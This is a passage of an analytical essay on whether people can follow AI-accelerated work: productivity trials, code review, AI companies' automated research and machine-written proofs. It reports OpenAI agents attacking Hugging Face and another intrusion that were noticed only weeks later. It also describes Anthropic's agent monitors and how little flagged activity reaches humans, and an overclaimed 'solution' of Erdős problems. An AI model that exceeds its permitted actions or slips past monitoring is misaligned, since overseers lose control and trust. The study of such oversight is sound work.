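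Two points matter because a game of Go often has more than two hundred moves, and small advantages add up. Even so, most of the gap between people and AI remains. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares players by Elo rating, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. No human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Taken literally, that 1,285-point difference means the strongest human would win about one game in 1,600. This estimate is rough because people always lose to a program that strong, so games against them can't be used to measure its strength.

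It is also unclear how much of the improvement was understanding. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. Memorising the openings a program plays most often would produce the same pattern. The new moves that Shin and colleagues found suggest that players did more than repeat old advice, but a player can copy a new move as easily as an old one. The experiment with grandmasters is a better test of understanding, because its final test used unfamiliar positions.

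Professional Go players are nearly ideal students. They study full time, the rules never change, and they can have the program they learn from analyse any position. They learned a good deal in two years, but a modern program would still beat them almost every time. This fits only the weaker version of Sullivan's view, in which people can come to understand a stronger mind's work, but late.

The AI that Go players were learning from also kept improving. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017 and said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Even if Ke Jie had spent those months learning everything AlphaGo Master could teach him, he would still have been far behind AlphaGo Zero.

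### Noticing how AI affects one's own work

Keeping up includes noticing what has already happened. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that this can be surprisingly hard, even when the change is to one's own work. METR ran the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

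Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so even at the low end, the developers were wrong to believe that AI had sped them up.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) published the results of a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than in early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

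The trial had run into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Developers who switched to other work while an agent was running also struggled to say how long a task had taken them.

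For the question of keeping up, the mistaken belief matters more than the slowdown, and nobody has properly tested it again. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers and noted that, as far as it knew, the 2025 trial was still the only study to compare people's estimates with experimental results on the same measure for the same people. That trial had only 16 developers, and the tools they used are now old. If most developers today say that AI makes them faster, they may well be right, but they would probably have said the same in early 2025.

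The people in the survey typically reported working three times as fast with AI, while their answers about the value of their work suggested an increase of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in an hour instead of a week, but without AI she would never have made the chart. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

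Another approach uses records of people's conversations with AI agents to estimate how much time the agents save. METR (2026) did this in February with 5,305 records from seven of its staff. An AI system estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer working alone, and the results ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. METR treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit.

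Errors like these would make it harder to tell whether a takeoff had started. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, relied on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much more productive Claude made them. If people inside an AI company can't judge their own productivity gains to within a factor of two, the company could pass the threshold some time before anyone realised, or announce that it had passed when it hadn't.

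### Understanding what one has delegated

Someone who hands work to an AI system may get a good result and learn nothing from it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes the results of a randomised trial to find out how much this matters. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, whom Anthropic employed for the trial, recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, and asked them to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

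The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users had finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had known a quiz was coming. A likely reason for the gap in scores is that the engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them themselves.

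How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who let it write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. Those who asked it to explain things, whether or not it also wrote code for them, averaged at least 65%, about as much as people without AI. But some of these groups had only two to four members, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better engineers.

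Anthropic designed the quiz mainly to test whether people could read code, find faults in it and grasp the ideas behind it, because they would need these skills to supervise an AI system's work. A supervisor needs to be able to see that a program is wrong much more than she needs to know the exact wording of a command. These skills would still matter if AI systems wrote all the Trio code, even though people have always relied on things they couldn't build themselves.

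Newer trials have had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI scored 89% on a coding assessment, while 26 who worked alone scored 69%. But the students who worked alone remembered more about their code. Right after the session, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of the students who used AI. Two days later, 41% of the students who used AI couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students who used AI had apparently taken in less during the session.

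The students with AI had also spent less time on the work, averaging 5.9 minutes on one task compared with 11.4 for those without it, so part of the difference may come from less exposure to the code. Time probably can't explain the whole pattern, because the engineers in Anthropic's trial took nearly as long with AI as without it and still learned less. Remembering a line of code is also a weaker sign of understanding than finding a fault in it.

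The students and engineers in these trials used assistants that answered requests, whereas agents do more of the job. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with coding agents, which improved productivity but harmed understanding.

The loss isn't inevitable. In a trial with 54 learners, *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares an ordinary AI assistant, an AI teacher, and a system that gives learners realistic coding problems and a place to run and correct their programs. The teacher and the practice system both withheld complete solutions. Learners with the practice system improved most, whether they started above or below the middle of the group. The people who built the system also ran the trial, so an independent test would be useful. But learners were assigned at random, so the trial is better evidence about ways of using AI than the small groups in Anthropic's trial.

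So AI can help people understand, provided they still do much of the work. This takes time, which a company in a hurry would save by letting the AI system do it all. Field data from software teams can show which approach people choose when they don't expect to be tested.

### Conditions that a takeoff wouldn't offer

All these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer, or at least having a standard to compare people with. Rahman and colleagues could count mistakes because experts had already checked the claims, and Schut and colleagues could compare people's answers with AlphaZero's moves. A researcher judging a new training method during a takeoff would have no such answer or standard. She wouldn't know whether she was right 58% of the time or 88%, so she would have to rely on how confident she felt. Confidence was somewhat useful as a guide to accuracy after the debates, but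 it was misleading after a talk with a single consultant, which is the more usual way of using an AI system.

The participants could also take their time. Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each claim. At that rate, a researcher whose AI system proposed a hundred changes a day would need more than 18 hours to judge them all. Having several people vote would improve accuracy, but if three judges each considered every change, they would need 55 hours in total. The researcher could judge only the important changes if she had a way to identify them.

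Delegation might also make her a worse judge. The engineers who relied on AI in Anthropic's trial were weakest at finding errors, the skill needed to check an AI system's code. No experiment has followed people long enough to see whether this builds up over months of work. If it did, people would become less able to check AI work as the amount of it grew. Experienced people might be safer for a while, because they learned their skills before they had AI.

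Finally, the systems stayed the same while people studied them. Carro and colleagues used one version of Claude as their debater, and the grandmasters learned from a program that had finished training years earlier. METR's trials show how quickly results can become outdated when the systems change. The developers in the first trial worked with tools from February to June 2025, and the results came out in July. By February 2026, METR thought the effect had changed, and it could no longer recruit enough suitable people to measure it the same way.

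## What is observed in AI companies and software teams

Software teams and AI companies decide for themselves how much of an AI system's work to check, and their records show how much of it people read outside experiments. However, most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from the companies themselves.

### How much code people still read

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, a set of edits that a colleague can examine before it merges into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

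Developers roughly reached the target in the tenth month. They averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect was a roughly 1.5-fold increase.

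The company's output of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
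| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers' workload grew even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number reviewed by people more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61.

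Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading or a glance, and the records don't show which.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. They warn that these are coarse measures. Someone has to notice a bad change before it can be undone, so a team that reads less of its code might undo less of it. Code that works today but is hard to modify may not cause trouble for years.

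Automated reviewers catch bugs that people miss. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's use of Claude, described a test of an automated reviewer on old changes to the company's code. If the reviewer had examined every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that Anthropic's engineers missed and that later caused trouble on the claude.ai website.

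But human reviewers also learn what their colleagues have changed. If no person has looked at a third of a company's recent changes, there are fewer people to ask when something breaks. The company in the study by He and colleagues apparently kept its program running, but its staff's shared knowledge of that program was probably shrinking.

The evidence from publicly developed software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents appeared. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For "fleet operators",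 presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

He and his colleagues found something similar inside their company. When they compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, reviewers were just as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones, which took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. So reviewers don't seem to have been less careful with AI-written code. There was too much code of every kind to review, and human-written code also got less review.

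Other projects are less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members, though they presumably knew the code less well. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

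### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun is an extreme case. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, which Sumner began in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In 2026, AI agents translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The Rust version had 535,496 lines. To read them all in those 11 days at two seconds per line, the engineer would have needed 27 hours a day.

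In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He also discloses that he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and so benefits from the story.

Sumner had several ways to check that the new version worked without reading all of it. Bun already had a large set of tests, which the old version passed. According to Sumner's note on the pull request, reposted by bubbles.town, the new version passed them on every platform, ran at least as fast, and fixed several memory leaks. The Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into a form a computer can run, also helps programmers catch and prevent memory errors, which had taken up an enormous amount of his team's time. The programmer Willison (2026) adds that Sumner used trial runs and adversarial review, in which a reviewer looks for faults.

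Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began running on the new Bun on 17 June, three weeks before Sumner published his explanation. He wrote that, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux, "barely anyone noticed". Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained a version of Bun newer than any public release. An outsider with some skill could still find out what had happened, but only because Sumner had said where to look.

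It is a good result when people don't notice a change to a program they rely on. Bun was also unusually suitable for this kind of work because, unlike a new training method, it had an earlier version to compare against. People could check almost anything about the new version against the old one, just as they could check the factors of 8,633 by multiplying them. The new version also kept the same architecture and data structures, so people who knew the old code could probably find their way around the new code.

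People can sometimes check an AI's work by counting errors instead of running tests. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The engineer could confirm the result by watching the number of errors fall, without being able to explain most of the fixes.

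### What the researchers still decide

According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines regardless of quality. It also says that human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

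Anthropic published anonymous remarks by its employees. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on good days everything is automated and nothing they do seems to matter, while on bad days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." We can't tell how many colleagues feel the same way, but the remark describes one way of failing to keep up, in which someone takes part in the work all day and discovers only when it goes wrong that they haven't followed it.

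In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

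Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people were still closely directing about two thirds of it. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings. The rise could also exaggerate the underlying change for two reasons. First, if many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all over it. Second, the line depends partly on what the person does. A researcher who gets tired of checking every step and stops has gone from directing to supervising, so an index like this might rise even if the AI system is no better than before.

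OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives comparable figures, also self-reported. OpenAI published it at about the time its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

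Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. A researcher with an average share would have nearly 25 hours of agent work to follow in an eight-hour day. If she did nothing else, she could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of it.

The agents still needed help. In the six months before the post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is decent evidence that researchers were following the work, because you can't usefully correct an agent without some idea of what it is doing. But in a large minority of those tasks, nobody intervened. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

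Both companies say that people still make the important decisions. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. As evidence, OpenAI gives a breakdown of what its agents write, in which high-level planning is a tiny fraction. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. "Drop the first idea and try the second on a larger model" might commit a team to a month's work, so planning would remain a small share of the text even if agents did most of the planning.

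Anthropic has more direct evidence about judgement. It looked at 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model from November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 64% of the time.

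Anthropic had chosen those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher easier to beat. On a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People usually don't know when they have taken a wrong turn, so they often wouldn't know when to take Claude's advice.

One Anthropic project suggests how small the human part of research can become. It studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, and methods could be scored by the share of a performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized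 models.

Researchers may also be learning less from each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with running a script. Claude is faster, but the employee called every request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Most of those favours were probably a nuisance to somebody, but people also learned from them what their colleagues were doing and whom to ask about it.

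### Is the research itself much faster?

Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index does indicate that, but Claude driving a quarter of the research doesn't mean that Anthropic gets a quarter more research done. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the company's August risk report, from the same month as the 26% figure. In it, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document that Anthropic published in September, likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI.

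Anthropic says the slower parts of the work hold back the rest. Work has to wait for human review, and the company says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

If research is moving less than twice as fast as before, researchers have more than six months to take in what used to arrive in a year. That is much easier to keep up with than the software intelligence explosion Davidson and Houlden described, in which they thought three or more years of progress would more likely than not arrive in one. But the amount of code and the number of experiments have grown much faster than research progress, so people have more to look through for each real advance.

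Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, was more sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI's post says that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. Success rates are hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They tend to assign harder work once an agent can manage the easy work, so the rate could stay flat even as agents improve. It could also rise because researchers have learned which tasks to keep away from agents.

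Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers read the agents' papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

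Two papers is a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger systems. Still, the result shows that human experts could tell good research from poor research by these agents. The experts had already spent months on the same questions, so a reviewer new to the subject, with ten more papers to review, would have found it harder.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the best-informed outside opinion, but readers can't check much of its reasoning. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access but had the right to remove confidential information. According to the report, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

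METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. These people had the data, worked with the systems, and in many cases had produced the acceleration they were trying to measure, so secrecy isn't the only reason it's hard to tell how fast things are moving. METR's trials with developers had already shown how badly people can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work.

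People outside the companies are in a weaker position. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence about automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Sullivan defined the cutting edge to include people who eagerly follow the work as well as those who do it. In 1998 those followers could read most of the important papers. Their successors have to wait for companies to decide what to tell them, which would limit them however clever they were.

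### How long the companies took to notice

In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI twice learned late what their own agents had done. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In August, OpenAI learned of another intrusion from 18 June, more than six weeks earlier.

A week is quick for an investigation, by most standards, but it is 168 hours, and Vinge's hard takeoff lasts less than 100. OpenAI's staff built and ran these agents, so they were as close to events as anyone could be, yet they would have missed an entire hard takeoff in that time. These incidents provide little evidence about anyone's ability to understand AI, since investigators could work out a good deal once they knew where to look. They failed at the first of the four abilities, which usually seems the easiest.

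Companies can improve at this, and Anthropic's September figures show some of what that involves. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another system examines the records afterwards. According to Raj, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

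The system also flags about 100,000 records a week for further review, and around 50 of the most serious reach a person. If people read all 100,000, at ten minutes each, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time readers. So it makes sense to let AI choose the 50, as long as it chooses well. The people who read those 50 can't know what was in the rest unless they sometimes read a few of those at random. These figures come from Anthropic itself, though it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to verify such claims.

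Once OpenAI's staff knew, they could act. On 20 July they temporarily shut down a service the company used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In late September it announced a broader pause, which covered training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had better safeguards.

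Outsiders have also interrupted the work. *The Pulse* reports that when Gergely met Sumner to ask about Bun, US export controls had made the model that did the rewrite unavailable.

In 2026, people could still stop at least some of this work without understanding an agent's reasoning. This counts against the idea that events are already beyond human control. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a takeoff, because each pause depended on someone noticing a problem and on a company being willing to lose time while its competitors carried on. The August pause also began after the attack was over, so it could only help prevent another one.

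OpenAI's figures also show that restricting one model can leave the total computing power used for training work almost unchanged. On 7 August, the company restricted where its new model Astra could run after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

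## Can mathematicians keep up with machine-written proofs?

Outsiders can rarely tell how well researchers at an AI company understand what their systems produce. Mathematics is easier to observe because theorems are precise, a proof either works or doesn't, and mathematicians discuss proofs in public. For many problems, though, only a few dozen people know enough to judge a proof. In the autumn of 2026, these people suddenly had hundreds of machine-written proofs to look at.

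### How a proof normally gets accepted

A mathematician who thinks she has proved something usually puts a manuscript online and gives talks about it. Specialists interrupt the talks with questions, and a few read the manuscript closely. A journal sends it to referees, who may take a year. If the result is useful, other people build on it and often find mistakes or shorter arguments. A mathematician explains in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that the profession has settled what is true by consensus for centuries.

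Mathematicians can take a long time to agree that a proof is correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof had about 250 pages of text and relied on a huge amount of computer calculation. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but that they couldn't check all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%, so he and about twenty collaborators rewrote the proof in a form that a computer could check. They finished in 2014.

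### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Most people who write formal proofs today use Lean, a programming language for writing a mathematical statement and its proof so precisely that a computer can confirm every step. Anyone can check the proof this way without trusting its author, just as they could multiply 89 by 97 to check that they are factors of 8,633.

Until recently, few mathematicians bothered to formalize their proofs so that a computer could check them. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the work "excruciatingly tedious" and quotes a 2005 estimate by the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. AI systems now often supply a formal proof, written in Lean, along with the ordinary one.

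Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the one people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets to write "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean will correctly accept this as a disproof. That mistake is easy to spot, but a similar one in the definition of a smooth fluid flow could be much harder to see. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes checking that the two statements match as the crucial part of verification that people still have to do.

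Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, replied that he had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found old papers that solved them. Lean doesn't check who deserves credit either. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, August 2026) reported complaints about a set of ten AI-generated results.

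Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using AI models to study the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By 22 August 2026, Lean had verified their main proof. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Scientific American, the two then went through the steps one by one, trying to write them so that other researchers could understand them.

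The two experts had spent much of a year on the subject and knew the proof was correct, but they had 16 days to explain it and didn't have time to finish. Word of their work reached OpenAI, and they published on 7 September, earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers was "AI slop".

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The next day, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, such as water and air. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth motion in three dimensions always stays smooth or part of the fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and speeds up without limit when a smooth force acts on it. The fluid forms a vortex that gets narrower and faster while its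 total energy stays finite.

About 10,000 agents worked on the problem and sent each other 2.7 million messages. They had a proof after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to formalize it in Lean.

People took longer to check the result. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge published its findings on 6 October, 28 days after the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result is probably right. But someone who works through the paper won't be reading the argument the computer checked. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

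Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, was "thrilled" that it had been solved. The institute had not accepted the proof as of September, IBTimes reported, and its rules require at least two years between publication and a prize.

Quanta Magazine explains that both OpenAI's proof and the one by Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The method builds a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which behaves well on its own. Specialists who knew the pair's papers already had a rough idea of how the new proof worked, but a proof with no human predecessor would be harder to follow.

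### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In May, it had shared one result from an unreleased model, a disproof of Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, it shared ten more in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

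OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Free Press Journal noted OpenAI's warning that some of the others could contain problems.

The first problem came to light in less than a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, some to repair proofs and some to correct claims or clarify assumptions.

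Seventeen out of 722 is only 2.4%, but people had read too few of the manuscripts for that to be a good estimate of how many errors there were. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

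The failures matter because OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family solves one problem, the model failed on about 3,600. If it wrongly marked 1% of those as solved and nobody caught the mistakes, about 36 false results would have ended up in the release. Lean would have rejected them, so they would make up one in six of the roughly 216 families without a Lean proof. The 1% is made up, but a model that is rarely wrong could still produce a release with many errors.

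Mathematicians mostly looked at results in their own fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive on one point, finding that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

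The best example of a proof that people could trust but not follow is probably that of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems. The manuscript came with a Lean proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, started reading the manuscript that night. Her husband, Aaronson, also a computer scientist, quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) as saying it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". The manuscript mentioned a lot of earlier research without explaining how it applied. Aaronson wrote the next day that hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet.

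One day is very little time to understand a major proof, since even human-written ones often take months or years to review. Moshkovitz's reaction shows how hard the text was to read at first, and she may well have understood it by Christmas. The number of proofs is a more serious difficulty.

### How long would it take to read them?

Suppose two specialists read each manuscript, and each can spare five hours a week from their own research and teaching. The time they need for one manuscript could vary enormously, so the table gives three possibilities. The third column shows what would happen if more than 8,000 mathematicians, the number who signed a statement criticising the Navier–Stokes announcement, could read anything in the release and shared the work equally. The last column shows a more realistic case, in which five specialists are responsible for thirty manuscripts in one field.

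| Hours per reader for each manuscript | Total hours for 722 manuscripts | Share of each of 8,000 people | Time for five specialists to read 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,552 | 1.4 hours | 19 weeks |
| 40 | 57,760 | 7.2 hours | 96 weeks |
| 200 | 288,800 | 36 hours | About 9 years |

Together, mathematicians have plenty of time to read everything. Even at 200 hours per manuscript, each of the 8,000 mathematicians would have less than a week's full-time work. But a number theorist can do little to check a paper about operator algebras, so the work falls to the few people who know its subject.

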